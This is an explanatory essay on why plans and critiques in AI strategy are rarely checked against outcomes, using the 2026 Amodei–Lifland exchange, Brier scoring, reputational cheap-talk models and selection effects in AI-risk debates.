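# What critics and planners are rewarded for when AI strategy is never scored

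## Why is criticism of AI strategy so rarely scored?

AI strategy is advice about what companies, governments and funders should do as AI systems become very capable. Executives, academics, officials and bloggers write it, often as plans or critiques of plans. A plan proposes a course of action, such as a law, a treaty or a company's rule for holding back a model. A critique argues that a plan will fail, sometimes specifying how. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, people who write or read these plans and critiques seldom learn whether the claims in them were right.

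An exchange from late 2026 shows why criticism of AI strategy is rarely scored. On November 30, Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlined a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block dangerous training or releases, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Amodei rejects a general pause and argues that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI "very small".

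The next day, Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland supports most of the proposals but thinks they do not go nearly far enough. Making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so the slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one.

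A good outcome would be only weak evidence that Amodei was right and Lifland was wrong, because a reckless plan can also succeed by luck. Suppose Congress passes Amodei's plan, no treaty follows, and humanity is doing fine in 2040. Suppose also that Amodei had put the risk of catastrophe under the plan at 2% and Lifland had put it at 20% (invented figures). The chance of avoiding catastrophe was then 98% on Amodei's estimate and 80% on Lifland's. A reader who began evenly split between the two should end up only about 55% confident that Amodei's estimate was the right one, since 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.80) ≈ 0.55.

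### What stands in the way of a verdict

The most basic obstacle is that we can observe only one course of events. Lifland estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental model improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. That claim is unusually precise for this field, but a delay is the gap between two dates, and people will see at most one of them, depending on whether Congress enacts the wait. So far Congress has done nothing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject.

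Amodei's own claims have the same gap. The idea behind Anthropic was that a careful company at the front of the field would make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist, and Amodei now writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". But that record can't show what the risk would have been without Anthropic. Deterrence plans are even harder to score. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff in which states hold back from destabilising AI projects because rivals would sabotage them. If no state ever attempts such a project, the threat may have worked, or no state may have intended to try.

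Researchers have had to use simulations to score judgements about untaken paths. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on counterfactual forecasting and tested its methods by having hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, on the grounds that nobody can re-run history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a computer strategy game, Freeciv. Forecasters read a report on the state of play and answer questions about what comes next, and the researchers then run the game forward and mark the answers. This can identify who reasons well about Freeciv, but it doesn't show whether the same people reason well about Washington and Beijing.

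Even claims about the path actually taken can take a long time to score. If making AI safe takes many years of slowdown, nobody can judge Lifland's critique until many years from now, when the laws, the models and probably the participants will have changed. Claims about the near future are easier to check. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with a dated timeline for AI speeding up AI research. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared that estimate with the scenario and found progress running several months ahead of it. This check was possible because the scenario included dates and METR later measured roughly what it described.

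Plans rarely offer either, and people disagree about how to do the measuring. One proposal for slowing AI would have companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values it as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. If the measure is disputed, two honest observers can disagree about whether a company kept to the plan, let alone whether the plan worked.

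Much of the remaining difficulty comes from vague wording. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) observe in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Amodei puts no number on "very small", and neither does Lifland, who adopts the phrase. Lifland also has to infer part of the position under attack, conceding that Amodei never explicitly says domestic measures would be enough. "Many years" and "likely required" are not much more precise. Vague wording also makes failed predictions easier to excuse. Tetlock, whose earlier study collected predictions from 284 experts, found two standard excuses, that the predicted event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Both are available to a critic whose predicted disaster doesn't happen and to a planner whose promised safety doesn't arrive.

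Good criticism can also prevent its own predictions from being tested, by getting the plan changed. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) said this arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. Charlie Bullock of the group LawAI was more specific, predicting that outside evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price because the draft did not require them to be licensed. Within days, the company told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording that overrode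 state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of November Amodei was calling for testing by government agencies or by organisations they license.

If Congress passes something like the November version, the race to the cheapest audit that Bullock predicted won't happen, and nobody will learn whether it would have happened otherwise. The record would look the same if Bullock had been wrong but equally convincing. A critic in this position can earn credit for persuading Anthropic to change its plan, but not for predicting correctly. Even the credit for persuasion is uncertain, since Anthropic might have changed its mind anyway.

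Finally, if advanced AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to credit the critics who foresaw it or blame the planners who dismissed the danger. People can only score predictions in a world where extinction hasn't happened, so predictions of extinction by a given date can only count as misses and dismissals as hits, whatever the true risk was. Smaller disasters could still count as evidence, but they are also rare, and Lee and colleagues list the rarity of extreme events among the standing problems of real-world forecasting tests.

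Criticism of AI strategy is much harder to check than an attack on an AI model. A tester who thinks a chatbot's safeguards will fail can send it a prompt meant to extract, say, instructions for making a weapon, and see whether it supplies them. The tester can repeat the prompt a hundred times and report a success rate, then run the same attack on the old and new versions after the company patches the model. Borderline answers need a judge, but the dispute can be settled in an afternoon. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay on automating strategic thinking, concedes that strategy is harder to verify than coding or mathematics and adds that human thinkers face the same difficulty as machines.

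### What a score would require

Scoring means comparing a stated judgement with what happened, using a rule fixed in advance. The judgement must also resolve, meaning that an agreed test settles it as true or false. "The waiting period will not be enough" never resolves because no test for "enough" has been agreed, whereas anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether "Congress will enact a waiting period of at least 60 days by the end of 2027" was true.

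The usual rule for claims stated as probabilities is the Brier score: the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose a critic gives a 90% chance that a plan will miss a stated target, the planner gives 20%, and the plan misses:

Critic: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01  
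Planner: (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64

If the plan had met its target, the critic would have scored 0.81 and the planner 0.04. Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and also rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes the chance is *p* but announces *q* expects a score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so shading a forecast to please an audience worsens the score on average. The US intelligence community ran a forecasting tournament scored by this rule from 2011 to 2013. As Tetlock and colleagues describe it, research teams forecast more than 200 questions on subjects such as oil prices and changes of national leadership, with answers that somebody could later look up.

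A person is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can only be measured over a long run of judgements, which strategists do not produce. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, used 1,417 questions to build a test that can detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score, a measure of accuracy, between AI forecasters. FutureSearch, the company where they work, reports that its own system's clearest lead was 0.010, with a margin of error of about ±0.003 on 1,810 questions. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so on 30 questions it would be about ±0.023, more than twice the lead. Strategists may differ in accuracy far more than good forecasting systems do, in which case fewer questions would suffice. But a critic with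 four or five checkable claims in a career has no statistically meaningful track record, even if all of them came true.

### How missing scores distort judgement

When accuracy brings no reward, critics and planners can still gain readers, donations, jobs and the good opinion of colleagues. These rewards can distort what the public hears in three ways, each of which needs a different remedy.

People may say what benefits them while thinking something else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, for example, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Amodei's request that new recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who need to show they fit the culture will cite the practice to get the job, and that rival companies will then overestimate how much recruits care about it. The formal theory of advice that nobody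 can check starts with speakers like these, who may gain by misreporting what they know. Anonymity helps in such cases because it removes that gain.

People may also come to believe what they are rewarded for saying. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That could equally describe someone hiding doubts, someone who has acted on a belief for years and no longer doubts it, or someone who is correct. Critics face the same pull if their subscribers and donors came to them for warnings. An anonymous survey would not detect motivated reasoning, because respondents would sincerely repeat what they say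 in public.

People whose views go unrewarded may also leave. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. If 30 people at a company of 100 held this view and 20 of them resigned, the share of dissenters would fall from 30% to 12.5%, though nobody had lied or changed their mind. An advocacy group can lose its least worried members in the same way. This is a selection effect, a bias caused by which people or arguments reach the audience, and finding it requires asking the people who left. Audiences also select. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* suggests that the most popular intellectuals are better at marketing than at analysis, and that accuracy often doesn't help an idea spread. The essay offers this as an impression, without data.

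A distorted incentive does not show that a claim is false. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Part of that charge is a factual claim that compliance costs are fixed and that the makers of many small, customised models could not bear them. An economist could investigate this without knowing either man's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and maintains this objection even if the concern about AI is genuine. A commercial stake plainly matters to the question of who should control the pace of AI, but it has no bearing on how long a 60-day wait would delay anything.

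A speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from the mere fact that the speaker said something. If Amodei would call the risks manageable whether or not they were, then hearing him say so should not make a listener think it either more or less likely that they are. Likewise, if a critic would have found any company's plan inadequate, a reader learns nothing from the verdict alone and still has to examine the reasons behind it.

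## What does an adviser gain from honesty when nobody can check the advice?

Readers who cannot check an adviser's claims still form an opinion of the adviser, often from little more than the claims themselves. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models how this affects an adviser whose only aim is to seem accurate. The paper is about newspapers and broadcasters, but the mathematics applies equally to a think tank, a company's policy team or a blogger. In the model, some advisers report the opposite of what their evidence showed, even though nobody has a political preference or a sponsor and readers want only the truth.

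### Why agreement looks like competence

The model has two possible states of the world. Here, a certain plan for AI will either fail or work. Readers hold a prior probability, θ, that it will fail. In the examples below, θ is above one half, so readers expect the report "it will fail". A company's own staff might instead expect "it will work", and the same results would hold with the labels swapped.

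An adviser then studies the plan. A perfect adviser always discovers the truth and reports it. An ordinary adviser gets a signal, a piece of private evidence that is correct with probability π, and can then report either state. Advisers know their own type, but readers know only what share of advisers is perfect. Readers see the report and use Bayes' rule to revise their belief that this adviser is perfect. That belief is the adviser's reputation, and future earnings rise with it. Readers also learn the true state with probability μ, the feedback probability, before they judge the adviser.

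Readers who expect a plan to fail have good reason to think better of an adviser who predicts failure. Ordinary advisers make mistakes, and if most plans of this kind fail, most of those mistakes are predictions that a failing plan will work. Ordinary advisers therefore say "it will work" slightly more often than perfect ones do. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper that reports a successful cold fusion experiment. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information, and should do so even if they care only about the truth. Canice Prendergast had earlier found that subordinates have a similar incentive to say what their manager expects when the manager has some information too.

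Suppose half of all advisers are perfect, ordinary advisers are right 80% of the time (π = 0.8), and readers put the chance of failure at 60%. Readers expect honesty. A perfect adviser will then predict failure 60% of the time, and an honest ordinary adviser 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. Since the two types are equally common, the adviser's reputation becomes:

After "it will fail": 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.56) = 0.517  
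After "it will work": 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.44) = 0.476

An ordinary adviser whose evidence favours the plan gains 0.041 by predicting failure anyway. The gain is small, but nothing offsets it if readers will never learn the truth.

Misreporting has a natural limit. If every ordinary adviser always predicted failure, only perfect advisers would ever say that the plan will work, and saying it would prove an adviser perfect. In equilibrium, where readers' expectations match what advisers do, ordinary advisers misreport just often enough that both reports earn the same reputation. Without feedback, the share of unexpected signals that they misreport is

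(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π]

which comes to 0.04 / 0.44, or 9%, at a prior of 0.6, and 0.10 / 0.35, or 29%, at a prior of 0.75. Other equilibria exist when feedback is impossible, all at least as uninformative, but this is the one that advisers approach as the feedback probability shrinks towards zero.

At a prior of 0.75, a prediction of failure from an adviser of unknown type would be wrong 3.6% of the time if advisers were honest, and misreporting raises that to 7.1%. A prediction of success, the unexpected report, becomes slightly more reliable, right 79% of the time instead of 75%, because fewer ordinary advisers make it. Readers should therefore discount criticism somewhat when the critic's audience dislikes the plan, and take any praise from that critic more seriously. They should also take a company's defenders more seriously when they concede a fault.

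Advisers can also lose when nobody can check their advice. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that when perfect advisers are rare, an ordinary adviser would earn more under a rule that compelled honesty, because readers would value the reports more. A private resolution to be honest doesn't have this effect, since readers can't observe it.

### How much checking honesty requires

Feedback changes the calculation because a perfect adviser is never wrong. If events contradict the advice, the adviser must be ordinary, and their reputation falls to zero. If events confirm it, their reputation rises to 1 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.556, whichever state occurred.

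Consider again the ordinary adviser whose evidence favours the plan, and suppose this adviser shares the readers' prior of 0.6 and wants the highest expected reputation. After seeing the evidence, the adviser puts the chance that the plan will work at

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.727

If readers are certain to learn the truth, honesty gives the adviser an expected reputation of 0.727 × 0.556 = 0.404, while misreporting gives 0.273 × 0.556 = 0.152, about 0.25 less. If μ is the chance that readers learn the truth, the adviser stays honest when the expected loss from misreporting, μ × 0.25, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − μ) × 0.041. This is true when μ is above about 14%.

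Raising the prior to 0.75 changes the threshold a great deal:

| | Prior 0.6 | Prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation after the expected report, unchecked | 0.517 | 0.536 |
| Reputation after the unexpected report, unchecked | 0.476 | 0.417 |
| Gain from misreporting if unchecked | 0.041 | 0.119 |
| Adviser's confidence in the unexpected signal | 73% | 57% |
| Loss from misreporting if checked | 0.25 | 0.08 |
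| Feedback probability needed for honesty | 14% | 60% |

The threshold rises so steeply because a stronger prior increases the reward for agreeing with readers and also makes the adviser less sure of the contrary evidence, and so less afraid of being checked. As the prior approaches 0.8, which is the accuracy of the signal, the threshold approaches 100%.

Assuming that half of all advisers are perfect is generous in any field. If only one in ten is, the thresholds rise to about 21% and 70%. The exact figures matter less than how they compare with the chance that advice on AI strategy gets checked. A dated forecast such as the timeline in *AI 2027* had a good chance of being checked within two years, probably enough to keep an ordinary forecaster honest before an audience with mild views. A claim that some company's plan lowers the risk of catastrophe has almost no chance of being checked.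 Feedback must also arrive while the adviser can still gain or lose by it. A verdict in 2040 gives no incentive to a critic whose next grant depends on what people think in 2028.

Strong priors are common in this field, and they point in opposite directions. The same 60% threshold applies to a writer whose newsletter subscribers are 75% sure that the companies' plans will fail and to one whose policy-team colleagues are 75% sure that the plans will work.

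### Evidence from the news

Gentzkow and Shapiro predict little slant where the truth comes out quickly, as with weather, sport and share prices, and more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy or climate science. Their evidence is consistent with this. Slant in weather reporting tends to be minor, and local sports columnists do not excessively favour the home team in their forecasts, even though their readers would presumably enjoy it.

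Gentzkow and Shapiro's low-feedback evidence is weaker. In the 2000 presidential election, almost 90% of newspaper endorsements in the poorest quarter of American states went to George W. Bush, against less than 55% in the richest quarter, and the vote leaned the same way. But an endorsement is partly a statement of values, and they call the pattern "by no means conclusive". They also cite a 1938 account of newspaper editors in the American South who privately opposed lynching while their papers almost universally condoned it. Those editors feared losing readers' goodwill and the revenue that came with it, which differs from fearing that readers would think them badly informed. Sport also differs from war in many ways besides the speed of feedback, so these comparisons can't isolate the mechanism.

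The first step of the argument, that people rate a source more highly when it agrees with them, has firmer support. In one survey, nearly 30% of self-described conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. The pattern was reversed for National Public Radio. A 1993 study found the same tendency in scientists, who rated experiments higher in quality when the results matched their own view of a controversial issue.

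An experiment in *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (Thaler, 2021) came closer to testing how advisers respond. It gave some American social media users the correct answers to factual questions on topics such as crime and immigration. These senders chose whether to pass a true or a false answer to another participant, who then rated how likely it was to be true. Paying senders according to that rating made them 7.3 percentage points more likely to send a false answer, an increase of about a third. The receivers knew how the senders were paid but did not rate their answers as any less likely to be true.

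Rewarding people for seeming truthful made them less truthful, as one would expect from the reputation model, but part of the mechanism was different. Senders could tailor each answer to the receiver's prior. Even at the same prior, paid senders lied about 7 points more often when the receiver's political party favoured the false answer, so they were catering to what people wanted to be true as well as to what people thought likely. Gentzkow and Shapiro leave such wishes out, so real audiences may give an adviser a stronger incentive to cater to them than the 14% and 60% thresholds suggest.

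### What rival advisers can expose

Competition reduces slant in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model because rivals can expose an outlet that misreports. One outlet has the scoop, and the others later learn the truth and publish it. In *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's account of the research for general readers, Shapiro said that with many independent voices, "the truth will come out eventually". Common ownership can remove this benefit, since outlets with one owner have less reason to expose one another. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that television reports before the 2000 election treated Bush and Al Gore more evenly in markets with more competition.

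If that is so, having more rivals helps. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival has an independent 5% chance of exposing a false report. With three rivals, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 14.3% (1 − 0.95³), just above the 14% threshold. Passing 60% would take eighteen rivals.

AI strategy has many rival advisers, but the model assumes rivals who know the truth. Amodei and Lifland disagreed about how much slowdown safety requires, and neither could look up the answer. Readers can infer from such a disagreement that at least one adviser is wrong, but not which one. METR's measurements of how fast Anthropic's AI models improve are closer to what the model assumes, because they bear on a fact that someone with access can observe. One more evaluator with access to company data would add more to the feedback probability than a hundred more commentators. The field would also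 start to resemble a market with a single owner if one or two donors funded most of the critics, or one company funded most of the defenders.

### When checking is certain and honesty still fails

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that even certain feedback does not always produce honesty. "Cheap talk" is economists' term for messages that have no direct effect on the sender's payoff. In their model, the adviser wants only to look able, and the audience always learns the true state, so the feedback probability is 100%.

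The simplest case has two states and two possible signals. An adviser of ability *t* gets the right signal with probability (1 + *t*)/2, so an adviser of ability 0 is right half the time and one of ability 1 is always right. Advisers are assumed not to know their own ability. This suits AI strategy better than assuming they do, since people who seldom see their claims resolved can hardly know how good they are. If E is an adviser's expected ability, honest reporting is possible in equilibrium only if the prior probability of each state lies between (1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2. For example, if E is 0.4, the prior must lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

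The upper limit, 0.7, is also the accuracy of an average adviser's signal. Take a prior of 0.75 that a plan will fail, and an adviser whose evidence favours the plan. The adviser's own estimate of failure falls only to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.400 = 56%

An adviser whose evidence favors success still thinks failure is more likely than not. Readers will reward whoever turns out to be right, so the adviser predicts failure, as does an adviser whose evidence favors failure. A confident audience most needs this evidence, but readers who understand the incentive learn nothing from either prediction. They still put the chance of failure at 75%, although honest reports would have moved them to 56% or 88%.

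Letting the adviser give an exact figure, such as "56%", helps less than one might hope. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when evidence varies continuously instead of coming in two kinds, fully honest reporting is impossible except in special cases. One exception is an audience with no prior opinion. Otherwise, some signals make an adviser look more able than others, and the adviser wants to claim one of those. In the cases they work through where ability is unknown and the prior is centred on one value, the adviser is drawn towards what the audience already expects, because an extreme report looks like the result of bad information.

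Suppose readers expect AI to automate AI research in 2030, and an adviser has evidence pointing to 2034 that deserves about as much weight as the readers' prior. If uncertainty on both sides is bell-shaped and readers take claims at face value, the adviser does best by saying that the evidence points to 2032. Readers then average that with their own view and settle on 2031, when they should have settled on 2032. Readers who realize the adviser is shading the claim do no better, because they can no longer tell what evidence lies behind it. The adviser can still tell them whether the evidence points to a later or earlier date than they expect.

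An adviser would gain nothing by shading a forecast under the Brier score, which applies a fixed formula to the stated probability. Readers in these models instead use the report and the outcome to judge what sort of adviser would have said that. So even an audience that eventually learns the truth doesn't reward honesty the way a scoring rule does. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that suitable payments tied to the report could restore honesty.

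Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the two-signal case in a laboratory with 94 participants. Reporters saw the colour of a ball's outer shell and sent a message about it to an evaluator. The evaluator saw the message and the colour of the ball's core, then judged whether the shell had been informative. The shells were informative in half the urns, so E was 0.5 and honesty could be an equilibrium only at priors up to 0.75. Once participants had some experience, they chose a truthful plan 49% of the time at a prior of 0.6 and 37% of the time at 0.8, which is above that limit.

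The difference is modest but in the direction the theory predicts, and people misreported about half the time even where honesty would have paid slightly better. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time under both priors, 30% were mostly truthful under both, and only 15% switched as the theory predicts. Some people evidently tell the truth even when misreporting would pay them more. When Meloso and colleagues replaced the human evaluators with computers that trusted every report and updated correctly, reporters at the milder prior did learn to be honest.

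In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani says firms should trust experts more when the matter is uncertain, and less when the firm already has good information. For AI strategy, this means that advice deserves the most trust on questions where the audience has not made up its mind. A funder who is already 90% sure that a plan is hopeless or sound will learn little from commissioning a report on it.

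### How well the assumptions fit AI strategy

In both models, the reader sees only the adviser's conclusion. Actual plans and critiques also give reasons, and a reader who can follow them can judge the adviser without relying on prior belief or waiting for the outcome. For instance, Lifland's estimate of the delay from a waiting period rests on steps that another forecaster can examine. To that extent the models are too pessimistic. They fit best where the argument ends in a judgement that nobody can break into steps and examine, such as whether a company's management will keep its word under pressure.

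*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an expert and a quack. The judge has some private knowledge that can expose a bluff, just as someone who knows that the Romans had no numeral for zero can catch a false historian. In the best equilibrium for the judge, the expert tells the truth. This requires the judge to favour the more extreme story when both are plausible, which cancels the quack's advantage from sounding moderate. If the judge tosses a coin instead, the incentive to move towards the expected answer returns.

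A government choosing between two advisers, or a foundation choosing between two applicants, is in roughly this position because it has to select one rather than just form opinions about them. But in the basic version of the model, one speaker is an expert who knows the truth perfectly, and even the more general version works only if the judge knows enough to catch some mistakes. It is doubtful that anyone is such an expert on whether a treaty would hold or a slowdown would last long enough.

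Advisers in these models also have no stake in what the audience does with the advice. Amodei and Lifland both want particular laws and presumably care about more than seeming clever, so the pressure these models identify is one of several. A stake can push advice away from what the audience already believes as easily as toward it, since someone trying to change policy has to tell people things they don't yet believe.

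Ottaviani and Sørensen also assume that the adviser's report does not affect the state or what the audience can later observe. In AI strategy it can, as may have happened with Anthropic's draft AI bill. If an influential adviser says a plan will fail, the plan may never be tried, so a prediction of failure is less likely to be tested than a prediction of success. This adds to the reward for predicting failure when the audience is sceptical, and partly offsets the reward for predicting success when the audience favours the plan.

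Repetition might offset some of this. According to *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), Klein and Mylovanov showed in 2017 that an adviser with a long horizon and repeated chances to give advice may return to honesty. That is more encouraging for people who forecast model releases or benchmark results every few months than for someone who spends a decade defending or attacking a single plan.

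The assumption that fits AI strategy worst is that an adviser has a single audience with one shared prior. People who follow AI strategy disagree sharply, and the effect on advisers depends on who reads whom. Suppose, in the earlier example without any feedback, that half of an adviser's readers put the chance of failure at 75% and the other half at 25%. Saying "It will fail" gives the adviser a reputation of 0.536 with the first group and 0.417 with the second, and saying "It will work" reverses those figures. Either report averages 0.476, so the adviser gains nothing by slanting, and even a slight chance of feedback favours honesty.

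Few advisers have such evenly divided readers, because readers choose whom to follow. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that outlets can each end up serving one group and slanting towards it. In a later review, *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) conclude that competition has ambiguous effects when audiences differ. Rivals can expose one another's errors, but two outlets may also take more extreme positions than a single outlet that has to appeal to everyone. Critics are therefore under less pressure to slant when they testify before a divided committee of Congress than when they write for subscribers, and the same is true of company executives when they answer hostile questions in public rather than speak at a staff meeting.

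## Why can the more persuasive side of an argument be the wrong one?

Even if every adviser were honest, one side of a debate could sound stronger because it attracts more people willing to spend years defending it. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) describes this selection effect in arguments about whether AI will destroy humanity. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, puts the risk at around 10% and thinks something has gone wrong among people who treat catastrophe as almost certain. People who find the danger plausible join the field and build the case for it, while people who find it silly work on something else. A newcomer then compares arguments that specialists have refined for years with objections that have had little work put into them.

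Sempere quotes another Samotsvety forecaster, who compares the field to Christian theology. Far more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so its defenders have an answer ready for every common objection and sincerely feel that they win on the merits. The forecaster expects that a sceptic who walked away from AI risk would lose an argument about it today, but might do much better after years of work. This doesn't settle who is right, because people also prepare answers in defence of true views, as defenders of evolution have done for the standard creationist objections.

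A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the persuasive strength of an argument is a random draw from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that true and false conclusions draw from the same curve. One side has thought of 50 arguments and the other of 5, and each presents its best:

Best of 50: 2.25 on average  
Best of 5: 1.16 on average

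The side with 50 arguments will have the strongest of all 55 in 91% of cases (50/55), although it is right no more often than its opponent. It can keep this advantage even if being right makes good arguments easier to find. If every argument for the truth gets a bonus of half a standard deviation, the best of 5 arguments for the truth still averages only 1.66, well below the best of 50 arguments against it.

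A listener who knew how hard each side had searched could correct for this. With the same bonus for truth, an argument stronger than 2.25 should multiply the listener's odds on its side by about 3.1 if that side has made 5 tries, but only by about 1.9 if it has made 50. Listeners rarely know the number of tries, and they have no numerical score for an argument's strength.

### Answering doubters one at a time

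Sempere has heard enthusiasts remark that every newcomer has a different reason for rejecting the case for AI catastrophe, and that they can convince each newcomer, but only in individual conversation. The enthusiasts then answer each objection separately with their whole practised case, and nobody considers how strong the objections are together.

Suppose ten doubters each raise a different objection to a case, and an advocate persuades each of them that their own objection has only a 10% chance of being fatal. All ten are then nearly convinced, but if the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is fatal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

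Real objections often share a premise, which lowers that figure, and an objection that defeats one argument for catastrophe may not affect others. By the same arithmetic, a sceptic who persuades ten worried people that their ten separate disaster scenarios each have only a 10% chance has not shown that disaster is unlikely. The likelihood of catastrophe therefore depends heavily on whether it requires several things to go wrong together or only one of many. Sempere leans towards the first view and complains of social pressure to treat the question as closed.

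In *AI Safety* (2024), a doubter describes one such conversation, with an interviewer who mainly wanted to find out which premises seemed implausible to people who had not thought deeply about them. The doubter hoped the answers would lead to better learning materials. Objections collected this way could be weighed fairly together, or just used to write a better reply to each. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* takes a step towards a fair weighing by printing counterarguments beside the arguments. Under the argument that AI will intensify harmful competition, for example, it notes that AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations is unclear, but readers still have to combine all the entries into one judgement.

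### How much the replies take back

A commenter who finds the case for extreme risk very strong replied to Sempere that the search for arguments has diminishing returns, so ten times the effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. This is partly true in the model. If one side has made 1,000 tries and the other 100, the gap between their best arguments shrinks from 1.09 to 0.73, but the side with more tries still has the strongest argument 91% of the time. Its advantage disappears only if there are a limited number of good arguments and both sides have found most of them.

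The commenter thinks that has more or less happened, because the field is old and people have put a lot of effort into both sides. But the commenter concedes that much of the effort against has been shallow, of the kind that goes into an editorial or an office argument. Sempere also points out that many of the field's early arguments concerned kinds of AI quite unlike today's neural networks, and isn't sure which of them carry over. That makes the field's age less reassuring, and both sides may have to redo parts of the search as the technology changes.

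Sempere had noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many believers in AI catastrophe live, often come to think it more likely. The commenter replied that social pressure in the opposite direction is stronger everywhere else, because the idea sounds like science fiction. Both observations can be correct. A resident of a Bay Area group house and a professor whose colleagues laugh at the subject hear from different people, and should correct in different directions.

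An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, said their own risk estimate, near 5%, already allowed for worries like Sempere's. They find the arguments for high risk persuasive and partly defer to knowledgeable people with high estimates, but then lower the result because of those worries. The employee also saw a drawback to this discounting, because if readers halve whatever they hear, an advocate who wants them to believe 20% has to say 40%. Another commenter accepted that this incentive could exist but did not see anyone acting on it.

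The selection argument can also make people impossible to persuade if they use it to discount every argument from a practised side, and Sempere admits that this may have happened. Sempere's solution is to make predictions about AI progress and see whose assumptions do better, which again requires claims that somebody can check.

### Optimism has paid advocates too

AI companies have the money to make many attempts at a persuasive argument. Their policy, communications and safety staff work full time on the case that the company's models and plans are sound, and people who find that case absurd are unlikely to apply for the jobs. A legislator who hears from such a team and then from a volunteer critic is in the same position as Sempere's newcomer, with the sides reversed. The case for worry has paid staff too, since charitable funders have spent heavily on research into AI risk. So the useful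 question is which side had more time and money to prepare for this particular audience.

In a 2026 essay, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, faculty and students at Boston University, apply the same test to both camps. They discount company leaders' forecasts, such as Elon Musk's suggestion early that year that AI might be smarter than any human by December. They also discount arguments popular among academics, writers and artists. AI threatens these groups' income and status, and they can find ready-made objections in what the philosopher Dan Williams calls "a marketplace of rationalizations".

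One of their examples shows that a supply of arguments can be slanted without containing any falsehoods. Critics often point out that a chatbot query uses about ten times as much energy as a Google search did in 2019. Kumar and colleagues accept the figure, but calculate that a year of heavy chatbot use emits about 11 kg of carbon dioxide, less than a tenth of one per cent of the average American's 14 tonnes. They take the total growth of data centres more seriously. Most of the essay is about the arguments rather than the critics' motives.

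### Paying for the missing arguments

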